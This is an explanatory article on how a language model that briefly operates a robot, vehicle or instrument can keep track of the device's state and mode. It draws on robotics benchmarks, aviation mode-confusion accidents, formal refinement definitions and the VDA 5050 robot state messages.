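# What a language model must check when it briefly controls a physical device

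## A language model as a temporary operator

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text and usually images, that produces text in response to its input. That text can include commands, and when software passes them to a machine such as a robot arm, drone, vehicle controller or microscope, the model is operating that machine. Most such machines already have an operator, which may be a person with a handset, a fixed control program, or a neural network trained for the job. The model often takes over for only a few commands, because the usual operator is stuck or one step needs general knowledge, and then hands control back.

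*Brief control* is the period from *pickup*, when the model gains the power to command the device, to *handback*, when the model returns that power to a person, a controller or another model. Sending a few commands is easy, but their effects depend on the condition of the device when they arrive. For example, opening an empty gripper is harmless, but opening one that holds a full flask drops the flask. A model that has just picked up the device may have no information about how it got into its present condition.

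### One episode with a robot arm

Many research robots now run on a *vision-language-action policy* (VLA), a trained network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. VLAs can be good at reaching and gripping but still lose track of a task. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 43% of the failures of one VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, came from choosing the wrong target or losing track of which steps remained. The researchers therefore put a general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in charge of the VLA in simulated kitchens. They connected the two through a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, passes it readings and can refuse its commands.

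In one episode, the instruction was to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on the cutting board. The VLA received the whole instruction and started moving the robot. After every 160 control steps, or about eight seconds of motion, the language model could inspect new images from the left, right and wrist cameras, along with the positions of the robot's base, hand and gripper. By default, it left the VLA alone at these checkpoints.

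The hand reached the drawer where the peeler lay, then stalled. The harness credits progress toward an object only when the estimated distance from hand to target falls at least two centimetres below its previous minimum, or when the model verifies that the step is complete. The model first reworded the instruction as "Place the green-handled peeler on the cutting board," but the VLA picked up a knife and delivered that instead.

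The model then took control from the VLA. The harness allows this after two verified physical failures on the same step, or sooner after a drop, an unsafe motion or a confirmed grasp of the wrong object. The model wrote a short program of general-purpose motions, which guided the gripper to the peeler. The rules then call for a *readback*, a new measurement taken after a command to see what the command did. With the gripper at the peeler, the model returned control to the VLA, which completed the task.

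To hand control back to the VLA, the model must leave the base and hand where the target is visible and within reach, keep hold of anything already in the gripper, and reissue the instruction for the current step. After the VLA has moved briefly on its own, the model checks that the task is progressing again. If the model has to close the gripper itself, the harness also requires a new wrist-camera check beforehand and, after lifting, confirmation that the object moved with the hand.

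Across 200 simulated scenes, the VLA alone succeeded in 57.5% and the combination in 70.5%, with takeovers making up only 9.3% of the executed control steps. However, the model had the large advantage of having followed the episode from the beginning. A model that takes over a device it has never observed starts with much less information.

### Levels of connection

Engineers can connect a model to the same arm at several levels, and the level determines how much of the physical work the model does. At the lowest level, the model repeatedly outputs a torque, or turning force, for the motor at each joint, and no lower-level controller corrects a bad value.

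At the next level up, the model specifies a position for the hand, and a geometric calculation called inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that put it there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave their models a single motion tool that works this way. If the target is invalid, the tool returns an error and nothing moves. Otherwise, it returns the position the hand reached after the movement and the distance from the requested position. *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), a test of models on a Franka robot arm, separates read-only calls, such as checking whether a pose is feasible, from calls that change the physical state. The first physical call ends the round, and the model must take in the new image before it can choose another action.

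A language model can write a controller program that maps readings to actions. The program runs at machine speed, so the device can react without waiting for the model, but only in ways the model wrote into the program beforehand.

Ready-made skills hide more of the physics. The model calls a routine for grasping or walking, and the routine produces the motion. The routine may be a trained network or ordinary code. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), a roadmap for the field, treats a skill's report of success as intermediate evidence at best, because a grasp can run exactly as commanded and still miss the object.

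In the last arrangement, the language model supervises a trained policy. The VLA proposes motions or keeps acting, and the language model accepts, edits or replaces the proposed motions, or rewords the VLA's instruction. The peeler episode was mostly supervision, with a short stretch of generated code in the middle.

A model that controls a device at a higher level still has to check things, but different ones. A model sending torques has to track balance, contact and joint position by itself. A model calling a grasp skill can ignore those, but it must know whether the skill's starting conditions hold. A supervising model must judge whether a motion it did not generate is heading for the right object. Higher levels require less knowledge of the body, which can make them attractive for a temporary operator, but they also hide more of what is happening.

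### How much the level matters

The broadest comparison of these levels comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from five providers on toy control problems (such as balancing a pendulum), simulated four-legged and humanoid robots, a simulated arm in kitchen scenes, and a real Unitree Go2 robot dog. Depending on the task, a model drove the motors directly, wrote a Python controller, trained a controller by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), or gave high-level directions to a pretrained policy. Most combinations of model and task had 35 trials, and the main arm benchmark had 200.

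Their composite score, a normalised average over nearly all bodies and tasks, ran from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. An average over pendulums and humanoids is hard to interpret by itself. The more useful finding is that the score depended as much on the body and the interface as on the model. The models mostly failed at joint-level control. No model ever got the 29-joint humanoid up from a collapsed pose, and Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced while driving its motors but could not stand it up. On the arm, where the models commanded hand motions rather than joints, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks. The same models did much better when a pretrained policy handled the motion, although a model supervising a VLA on tasks the VLA already knew performed worse than the VLA alone.

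Small pieces of information made a large difference. Mythos Preview's score on a ten-task subset rose from 6% to 32% when it was given a cursor that it could move over the wrist-camera image to query the object and distance at that point. A plain compass reading helped every model configuration that steered the dog. Depth maps, which hold far more data, had almost no effect. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lacked orientation. This is encouraging for brief control, because a harness can easily supply a heading or a distance when the model takes control.

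The locomotion scores are upper bounds on real-time performance because, in the direct and code-control tests, the researchers paused the simulator while the model worked out its next action. Without the pauses, the models would have failed simply because they were too slow. The researchers did not pause the simulator during the arm tests.

The arm result was soon out of date. Two months later, in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had GPT-6 Astra command a simulated Franka arm without any learned policy. It succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on RoboLab, which consists largely of pick-and-place tasks. On the harder RoboDojo benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured 22.48% for Astra, above all 40 public robot policies on the leaderboard, and 0.88% for the older GPT-5.5 through the same interface, so the model matters a great deal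 too. Whole-body motion still lags. When Astra had to generate detailed movement for a humanoid to follow, none of the Galbot Team's five attempts at an obstacle course reached the goal.

A higher-level interface doesn't always help either. Grid Robotics cite results from *Embodied Skill Bench* in which restricting models to ready-made skills raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 11% to 63% but lowered GPT-6 Astra's from 92% to 61%. When Astra could choose whether to use a skill, its score recovered to 85%. A strong model can apparently lose more from a coarse interface than it gains.

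### Any connected robot

*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), an essay from MIT, argues that a general model could operate a very large number of devices if it can do useful work through interfaces it has never used before. Robot intelligence today mostly runs on the robot and is customised to each type of machine, so adding it is a deliberate choice that takes substantial engineering. A general model runs in the cloud and isn't tied to a particular body, so a robot's owner would only need to give it access to the robot's sensors and motors, perhaps through a software update, with no new hardware. On this view, capability could spread faster through existing machines even if no single robot gets better.

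Isola acknowledges that robots controlled by a language model still perform far worse than dedicated systems. He also notes that thinking time and internet delay leave gaps between commands, and that the model may be less reliable than established systems, which matters most in safety-critical work. A connection that gives a model access to a device could also give an attacker access. His hunch is that the delay and unreliability can be overcome.

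Some evidence supports the first half of the argument, that connecting to a device has become easy. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a researcher plugged a laptop running Claude Opus 4.7 into a robot dog, entered a prompt and approved the model's commands. The model completed four tasks, including connecting to the camera and the laser scanner, in 9 minutes 35 seconds on average. The faster of two human teams, which had help from an earlier Claude, had needed 181 minutes for the same four. The model then failed to get a beach ball back to its starting point, a task that requires noticing when the ball has gone off course, relating the error to the last push and adjusting the next one. This was one robot and three trials, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence that connecting to a device is becoming easy faster than interpreting its responses is.

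A software update that lets a language model command a robot adds no new sensors, which is also a reason for less optimism. The robot's interface reports what its designers thought the previous operator would need. That operator may have been standing next to the robot, so the interface may leave out things they could see for themselves.

### Situation awareness

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "situation awareness" for what an operator needs to know at such a moment. The usual definition comes from Mica Endsley in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". AI researchers also use the term for a model's knowledge of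 what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested or deployed (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025; *AwarenessBench*, 2026), but here it has the human-factors meaning.

For the arm in the kitchen, perceiving means registering that the gripper is partly closed around a knife and that the peeler is still in the drawer. Understanding means recognising that the knife is the wrong tool, so the task has not advanced, no matter how smoothly the arm moved. Projecting means working out that the knife will fall if the gripper opens now, or that the VLA may well go back to the knife if it regains control with the gripper in the wrong place.

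Operators can fail at each level separately. During a run on the real robot dog, Berman and colleagues watched Claude Opus 4.6 identify a small trash can ahead but conclude that the way was clear because the can appeared left of a crosshair on the image. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stepped in. This was a failure of comprehension, since the model had perceived the can. In simulated trials by Zhang and colleagues, Astra failed at projection when it reached for the next block and knocked over the tower it was building.

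The device is part of the situation. *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley's lecture to the Royal Aeronautical Society, lists what a pilot must know about the aircraft's systems: their status and settings, the flight modes and automation, any deviation from correct settings, and how degraded parts affect performance. Nearly all of this applies to an arm. The theory describes human minds, but using it for software doesn't require claiming that a model is aware of anything. Here it serves as a list of information that must be in the model's context or the harness before a command makes sense.

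### What a temporary operator lacks

An operator who has run a robot arm all morning knows that the drawer sticks and that the last two grasps slipped. A model taking over the arm has this information only if someone recorded it. Older history may matter less during a run. When Berman and colleagues cut the record of arm runs to the first ten turns plus the latest six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. But in those tasks the present scene held nearly everything the next action required, so the result is weak evidence that a model can do without knowing that a drawer sticks. Even a good record can mislead a model about the present. In an example from Grid Robotics, a record that the robot grasped a cup does not establish that the robot still holds it.

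A language model also lacks touch. People begin to correct their grip about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip, according to a figure Grid Robotics cites. If the interface measures force at all, the model receives it as a number in a message after the movement. Each turn takes seconds to tens of seconds, so a command is based on a reading that is already old when the command reaches the device.

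People who monitor automation have a milder version of this problem, which Endsley calls the out-of-the-loop problem. They are slow to detect a failure and to work out what state the system is in. A model may not have been monitoring the device at all before it takes control.

The other difference is that a temporary operator leaves the consequences of its commands to a successor at the end of the episode. A controller that stays in charge sees the effects a moment later and can correct them. Grid Robotics notes that a grasp can succeed in a way that obstructs the insertion that follows. The next controller then inherits an object it cannot use, even though the grasp met its own goal.

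### Reported, hidden and unmodelled state

The operator has to deal with three kinds of state. *Reported state* is the settings, sensor readings and alarms that the device's interface shows directly. On an arm, it usually includes joint positions and how far the gripper is open. *Hidden state* is a physical condition that matters but that the interface does not report, so the operator must infer it from measurements. On most arms, this includes whether the peeler sits firmly in the gripper, as well as an object's mass and surface friction, which cameras do not show. *Unmodelled state* is a hidden condition that the operator has not considered.

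Whether state is reported, hidden or unmodelled depends on the interface and the operator as much as on the device. For example, motors heat up over hours of work, and the same command can then produce a weaker or later motion. Motor temperature is reported state if the arm displays it and hidden state if it doesn't. It is unmodelled if the operator has never considered that a warm motor behaves differently, and such an operator won't think to account for it, however carefully they check the available readings.

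One of Berman and colleagues' navigation tasks comes close to testing this. The robot's goal is in plain view, but invisible walls block the direct path. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% on the task, and the newer Opus 4.7 scored 3%. The researchers attribute the drop to weaker replanning around obstacles the model cannot see. Repeated failure along a route that looks clear can be evidence of a hidden obstacle, but an operator can use that evidence only if it is willing to consider obstacles that no camera shows.

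An operator can ask about state it cannot see, but current models are poor at noticing when their observations don't provide the answer. Grid Robotics cite a test of questions that the observations could not settle, on which the best frontier model recognised 42.79% as unanswerable, compared with 91.17% for people. A model with this weakness will tend to treat its guess about the gripper's state as if it were a reading from the gripper.

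Reported state can also mislead in a more ordinary way. A device's *mode* changes what the same command does, and the operator may send a command meant for a different mode even when the interface displays the current one.

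## Mode confusion in aircraft and other shared-control machines

Most research on modes comes from aviation, because an airliner is a *shared-control* machine. The pilots command some of its behaviour, the automation commands the rest, and the automation can change mode without anyone requesting it. *Mode confusion* occurs when the machine's behaviour in its current mode differs from what its operator expects. This leads to *mode errors*, which are commands meant for a mode other than the current one.

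### Strasbourg and the MD-88

In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 was descending toward Strasbourg at night in poor weather. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, recount that an air traffic controller had demanded a last-minute change of path, which probably overloaded the pilots. The crew wanted to descend at a 3.3-degree angle, which meant descending about 1,000 feet per minute. But the autopilot was controlling vertical speed, so the "3.3" on its display meant 3,300 feet per minute. The pilots could not see the ground, and the aircraft crashed, killing 87 people.

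Pilots of such aircraft enter both kinds of target through one display, and the active mode determines how the autopilot interprets the number. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that the two targets sound very different when spoken, since one is in thousands of feet and the other in degrees, but look almost the same on the display. The cockpit indicated the mode, but the pilots had to look for it and combine it with a number that already looked right.

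The MD-88 case happened in a simulator, during a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions. Rushby (2002) describes it second by second in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. The autopilot's *pitch mode* determines how the aircraft climbs, for example at a fixed vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. Its *altitude capture* setting, once armed, makes the aircraft stop climbing at a chosen altitude. If altitude capture is not armed, the aircraft climbs past that altitude and keeps going.

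The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched the pitch mode to hold airspeed, and capture stayed armed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to its target for the autopilot to switch automatically to a pitch mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, which also disarmed capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel up to about 4,000 feet per minute. Before the automatic switch, this would only have changed the climb rate, but now it cancelled the levelling-off, and with capture disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

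As the aircraft passed its target altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His explanation was wrong, because altitude capture had armed. The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable was that the letters ALT disappeared from a small window, and nobody could have read that sign in a tenth of a second.

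A similar interaction contributed to the 1990 crash at Bangalore. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Within that range, selecting a lower altitude also activated a descent mode in which the engines went to idle and the programmed altitude limits did not apply. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash with the engines at idle.

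### What 20 airline pilots did not know

Mode errors are common. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, 73% of whom had inadvertently selected a wrong mode. A mode can also do less than the crew assumes. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reprinted a report from a Boeing 757 captain whose first officer had chosen a descent mode that gave no protection for the altitude restrictions later in the approach.

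Surveys and incident reports cover only the problems that pilots have noticed, so Sarter and Woods designed a simulated flight to expose others. Twenty airline pilots each made the flight of about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the type in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training for it. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built tasks and failures into the flight and, in quiet phases, asked each pilot what they would do in situations there was no time to simulate.

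Before takeoff, the pilots described how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Up to 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the throttles toward takeoff thrust and pushes them forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of the 16 realised they had missed it. The other four pilots included the step at once, though one did not know what it was for.

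The pilots were only describing what they would do, and some of the 16 might have noticed the levers moving in a real abort. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubt that they would, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to advance has no reason to hold them.

Other failures were in what the pilots did. After entering a new target, such as an altitude, a pilot has to engage a mode that will use it. Five of the six trainees forgot to do this, nine times in total, and two of the 14 experienced pilots forgot once each. In seven of these 11 cases, the pilot made every entry correctly but activated no mode. In the other four, the pilot started in a simple mode, typed the new target into the flight computer, and never switched to a mode that would use it. This may be partly because the keys and the mode buttons are on separate panels.

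The researchers also cut the radio signal that guides the final descent, which made its symbols vanish from the main attitude display. As in the MD-88, pilots had to notice that something was missing, and some took several minutes to do so even though they were looking straight at the display.

Experience helped pilots engage modes, but made a major difference on only three of the scenario's other tasks. Some pilots learned from the questions that they had gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Others could recite a rule but failed to apply it in flight.

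### A formal definition

The everyday definition leaves open what counts as a mismatch. A driver who doesn't know exactly when the car will react isn't confused, and neither is one whose picture of the car is simplified but good enough. Bredereke and Lankenau, computer scientists at the University of Bremen, wrote a definition that handles both. It uses four descriptions:

- REQ is the machine's behaviour, described only through events that someone outside the machine can observe.
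- REQM is the user's mental model of that behaviour.
- SENSE translates events in the world into events that the user perceives. It is imperfect, because noise can drown out a signal and every perception arrives late.
- SENSEM is the user's model of their own senses. It translates what the mental model predicts into what the user expects to perceive.

A user can check their mental model against the machine only by comparing what they perceive, SENSE(REQ), with what they expect to perceive, SENSEM(REQM).

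The comparison uses a relation called *failures refinement*. A *trace* is a sequence of events that a process can perform. A *failure* is a pair (s, X), meaning that after the trace s, the process may refuse the events in the set X. A process P refines a specification S when

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

In words, P does nothing that S rules out and refuses nothing that S requires. In Bredereke and Lankenau's telephone example, a caller who has just dialled expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone. Either is fine, because the caller's model allows both. A phone that started to ring itself would violate the condition on traces, and one that stayed silent would violate the condition on failures.

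An *automation surprise* is possible whenever SENSE(REQ) does not refine SENSEM(REQM). To get from surprises to mode confusion, Bredereke and Lankenau strip all four descriptions down to what matters for safety. Mode confusion occurs if and only if

SENSE_SAFE(REQ_SAFE) does not refine SENSEM_SAFE(REQM_SAFE).

A mode is a "potential future behaviour" of the machine, counting only behaviour that affects safety. Two conditions are different modes only if they could lead to different behaviour of this kind. By this standard, a gripper holding a flask is in a different mode from an empty one, whatever its display shows.

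Earlier researchers generally required the machine and the operator's mental model to be equivalent. Refinement runs in one direction only, so the mental model may allow more than the machine ever does. An operator who knows they are uncertain is therefore not confused. But a model that allowed everything, though never wrong, would never help the operator choose a command. Bredereke and Lankenau also warn that people quickly lose track when a mental model leaves many possibilities open.

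### The surprise comes late

A small example from the same paper shows why mode confusion is hard to catch. A machine accepts the inputs a and b and produces the outputs x, y and z. It has four modes, but the user's mental model has only three. If the user enters a four times, the machine produces x, y, z, x, exactly as expected. If the second input is b, this happens:

| | Input 1: a | Input 2: b | Input 3: a | Input 4: a |
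|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's output | x | y | z | z |
| Output the user expects | x | y | z | x |

The second input puts the machine into the mode that the user's mental model lacks. From then on, the user is wrong about the machine, but its outputs still match what the user expects at the second and third inputs. They first differ at the fourth.

A readback that matches the operator's expectation is therefore weak evidence about the mode, and it helps only if the other possible modes would have produced a different reading. The delay is especially awkward for brief control, because a language model that handed the machine back after the third input would have seen nothing wrong, and the next controller would encounter the unexpected behavior.

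The same delay occurs in real cockpits. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews usually discover their mistake from the aircraft's behaviour, and seldom from the displays. For example, they may notice that the aircraft has flown through a target altitude. By then there may be too little time to recover.

Bredereke and Lankenau applied their definition to Rolland, a powered wheelchair that can steer around obstacles while its user holds a joystick. Lankenau, an expert user, wrote down his mental model of the wheelchair. The two researchers then reconstructed its actual rules from the source code, and a program compared the model with the rules for every possible sequence of events.

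The program found two confusions that were new to the researchers. Lankenau had wrongly believed that the steering returned to straight whenever the wheelchair stood still. A driver with that belief may not set a sharp enough turn before moving off. The other confusion arises because a driver feels the joystick move immediately but feels the wheelchair accelerate later, so they can give a second command before perceiving the effect of the first. This hardly matters at 6 km/h, but it matters more for a language model that takes seconds to produce each command.

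After the researchers corrected the mental model, the program found no more confusions. That proof applies only to one expert's model, and only while he remembers it correctly.

The definition also distinguishes four causes of mode confusion. The operator may have wrong knowledge of the machine, misjudge which parts of that knowledge matter for safety, observe events incorrectly, or have a correct model but make a slip in following it.

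### Six causes in the design

Nancy Leveson's research group approached the problem from the machine's side. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues list the group's six design features that can lead to mode confusion:

- Ambiguous interfaces, where the same indication can mean different things, as with the "3.3" at Strasbourg.
- Inconsistent behaviour, where similar situations call for different responses. In a flight computer that the group modelled, a message to add drag means that the pilot must apply the speed brakes. The matching message to reduce drag requires nothing, because the automation will add thrust if the speed keeps falling.
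- Indirect mode transitions, where the machine changes mode without a command, as the MD-88's autopilot did when it began levelling off.
- Lack of appropriate feedback. The modelled flight computer can interrupt a descent to lose speed while the display of flight modes stays the same.
- Operator authority limits, where the machine overrides a command. Rolland brakes if an obstacle is dangerously close, whatever the joystick position.
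- Unintended side effects, where an action does what the operator wanted and something else as well, such as changing the mode when the operator enters a new target.

Rodriguez and colleagues based their flight computer on a pilot's guide for the MD-11 but invented many of the details, so these examples illustrate the categories and are not findings about a real aircraft. The group is still working on the problem. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted the group's general hazard analysis method to look for causes of mode confusion.

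Even people who know a system well can miss some of the ways it can enter a mode. Joshi and colleagues started with 19 known ways of entering a particular mode in one autopilot design, and formal analysis revealed two more. A device manual given to a language model will probably have similar omissions.

### Bad design or a biased operator?

In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (2001), Rushby argued that most reported surprises happen because the automation is so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". Its behaviour depends on transitions that the operator cannot see.

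Rushby's analysis of the MD-88 supports this. He described the autopilot with two variables: the pitch mode and whether altitude capture was armed. He compared this with a simple belief a pilot might hold, that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. A program tried the possible orders of events and found the failure in 0.24 seconds. Leveson and her co-author Palmer had already proposed a repair, keeping capture armed until the aircraft holds the new altitude. The program found a new surprise in the repaired version, where pressing the altitude-hold button early would disarm capture. Fixing that exposed another surprise. Rushby doesn't know whether his description matches the real autopilot, but experts had trouble making even this two-variable system predictable.

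He then added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment, and a light that was on exactly when capture was armed. If the pilot reset their belief from the light before every action, the program found no surprises after any action. This result depended on the repairs to the transition rules, because reading an indicator corrects for forgetting but not for faulty rules.

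According to Bredereke and Lankenau's summary, Hourizi and Johnson think this kind of account leaves out too much about the operator. In their view, people have gaps in their knowledge of the task and also look selectively for signs that confirm the mode they expect. If they are right, a better display would help less than a designer might hope, because a crew that expects an angle of 3.3 degrees can look at "3.3" and feel reassured.

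The Strasbourg crash fits both accounts. The MD-88 incident fits Rushby's much better, because an open mind would not have helped the captain in a tenth of a second. Woods and Sarter combine the two accounts in their summary, concluding that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, users have gaps in their mental models, and feedback is weak. Design seems more important, because it determines whether even a careful operator can succeed. Selective attention helps explain why operators miss an indicator right in front of them.

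### Adaptive cruise control

Many drivers now use adaptive cruise control, which has similar problems. It keeps either a set speed or a set distance from the car in front, and switches between the two automatically. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, analysed the international standard for it, ISO 15622:2018. They drew on Leveson's categories to write four properties that would make the mode predictable, then used a program to find every way the standard violates them.

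| Property | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The current mode, all inputs and all internal values together determine the next mode | 46 | 24 |
| The current mode, all inputs and the values visible to the driver determine the next mode | 38 | 12 |
| The current mode and the driver's input alone determine the next mode | 8 | 8 |
| The mode never changes without the driver's input | 24 | 18 |
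| Total | 116 | 62 |

Byrnes and Sturton traced the violations to seven ambiguities in the standard. For example, it doesn't specify whether the system first holds speed or distance when a driver activates it from standby, or which event takes priority if the car in front slows at the moment the driver presses cancel. And if both cars stop, a hidden timer eventually puts the system into standby, while the driver may believe it is still holding the car in place.

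To judge the danger, Byrnes and Sturton simulated the driver's car with one car ahead and one behind. The simulated driver acted on the wrong mode, then corrected the mistake 1.5 seconds later. Byrnes and Sturton counted a confusion as dangerous if it could cause a crash that an unconfused driver would have avoided. The cars started only 4.5 metres apart, at speeds of up to 40 metres per second, which is a harsh test. But the simulated driver always noticed the mistake within 1.5 seconds, while some of Sarter and Woods's pilots needed minutes to notice a failure. The 62 cases show where accidents could happen but don't measure how often they would.

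Other researchers have run user studies of how well cruise-control displays keep drivers aware of the mode. Byrnes and Sturton argue that a good display is not enough if the mode changes themselves are unpredictable. Where the standard leaves a choice to the manufacturer, two compliant cars can respond differently to the same button, so a language model that briefly controls a car can't predict its response from the standard alone.

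### What carries over to language models

A language model doesn't get tired or bored. It can reread a mode indicator before every command, or its harness can do so automatically, which is what Rushby's forgetful pilot needed. This takes little effort and removes one source of error, but the other causes in Bredereke and Lankenau's classification still apply.

Wrong knowledge is probably the most serious cause of mode confusion. Rushby cites work by Denis Javaux suggesting that experienced operators simplify their mental models over time by forgetting rare transitions and merging similar rules. Lankenau made this kind of mistake about the steering. A language model's knowledge of robot arms comes from text about many different arms, so it could plausibly mix them up in the same way, though none of these studies tested that.

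The harness can cause observation errors. If it passes the model a bare "3.3", without a unit or mode, it repeats the flaw in the Strasbourg display. Sending the unit and active mode with every value easily fixes this. The harness could also require the model to name the mode each command assumes, and refuse the command if the device is in a different one. This check would have stopped the MD-88 captain's adjustment if it had run when the command arrived, rather than when he last looked at the panel.

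The remaining error is the slip, in which an operator has the necessary information and still gets the mode wrong. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026) tested this with files instead of a physical device. An agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching a locked one. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background process toggled the lock on a random file. The announcement named the file but not its new state. The starting values and all later events stayed in the agent's prompt, so it could work out the state of every lock by counting toggles, as a person would with a mode button that has no light.

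The researchers used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are much weaker than the models that now control robots, so the exact rates may not transfer. When Qwen3-8B acted without writing out its reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a log file or the report were aimed at a locked file. When it wrote out its reasoning before each command, the rate fell to 1.4–2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to 3.4–4.8%.

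Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether a file was locked. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher "locked" rating to a randomly chosen locked file than to a randomly chosen unlocked one. Guessing gives 0.5. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last value written in its prompt was still current. When an odd number of toggles had made that value outdated, it scored 0.28, far enough below 0.5 to show that its answers favoured the outdated value. Reasoning raised that score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on outdated values with or without reasoning, close to guessing.

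An agent's own notes can also mislead it. In 75 test cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a toggle then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed its notes. With fresh reasoning and the notes in place, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file had also been toggled earlier, which suggests that the model was confusing one toggle announcement with another. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements in order halved these errors, from 26 to 13. A harness could easily number a device's mode changes in the same way.

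The least expected result is that showing a model the right mode doesn't ensure that it will choose a command that suits the mode. On a set of saved histories, the researchers placed a correct table of every file's lock directly before the command. Qwen3-8B could then answer questions about the locks almost perfectly, but without reasoning, 32% of its attempts still targeted locked files, down from 49% with no table. With its own reasoning and no table, the figure was 6%. The errors that remained with the table are a good reason to let the harness refuse commands as well as display modes.

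In 36 of the 75 cases where a toggle had just locked the file, Qwen3.5-9B reasoned and then checked the file's status instead of acting. With a direct reading, the operator doesn't have to infer the mode from past events, as long as the device offers the reading and the operator knows to ask for it.

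## What to read from the device before the first command

A model can request a reading only if it has been told that the reading exists, so it needs a list of what an unfamiliar device can report. The German car industry association (VDA, 2026) publishes something close to this for mobile robots in factories. Its VDA 5050 specification defines the messages between the robots and the fleet-control software that sends them orders. Each robot repeatedly sends a state message that covers most of what a new operator needs, and a separate factsheet gives its physical limits. Laboratory instruments have no such common format. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes vendor interfaces with different commands, data formats and safety rules, so a harness may have to assemble the list from several calls.

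### Identity, mode and jobs

The model should first confirm which machine it is connected to. Every VDA 5050 state message includes the manufacturer and serial number, which the harness can check against the task. If two identical arms share a bench and the model is connected to the wrong one, its readings will be accurate but irrelevant to the task. Every later command depends on the machine's identity, as do the calibration values, which are specific to each unit.

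The active mode also affects how far the model can trust the other readings. VDA 5050 has seven operating modes. In the startup mode, the rest of the state message may be incomplete or invalid. In the mode called "intervened", a person steers the robot from a control panel, but the robot keeps its order. The model shouldn't treat the robot as free in this mode, because if the person switches straight back to automatic, the robot resumes that order and could drive to a destination the model didn't set.

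The model also has to check whether the device has unfinished jobs. Under VDA 5050, a robot is idle only if none of its route remains and every action has finished or failed. A busy robot rejects a new order and returns a warning. Yang and colleagues note, however, that some instruments return from a command immediately and have a separate query to check whether the operation is complete. A model that treats the return as completion may send its next command while the device is still moving.

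*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory system in which software claims the instrument and checks its state and whether its queue has room before submitting a measurement. Immediately afterward, the software polls for launch failures. Any command that needs exclusive use of the device depends on these readings, but they do not show whether another operator still has permission to send commands.

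### Motion, stored energy and load

A mobile robot that reports its coordinates over VDA 5050 also sends a true-or-false "localized" flag. When the flag is false, the coordinates are unreliable and the robot must not resume automatic driving. The message can also include a localisation score between 0 and 1, but only for logging and display. A model that sees both could easily choose a route because a score of 0.7 looks good enough, even when the flag is false, so the harness should act on the flag.

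The "driving" field covers only travel across the floor, so a robot can report that it is not driving while its forks are coming down. Before sending a command that assumes the device is still, the model needs to check the state of each moving part.

Stored energy is energy that can still move or harm something after commands stop, such as that in a raised load, a spinning rotor or a pressurised line. Devices seldom report it in its own field, so the model has to work it out from height, speed, pressure or temperature. The safe way to stop depends on stored energy, since cutting power to an arm without brakes lets the arm fall.

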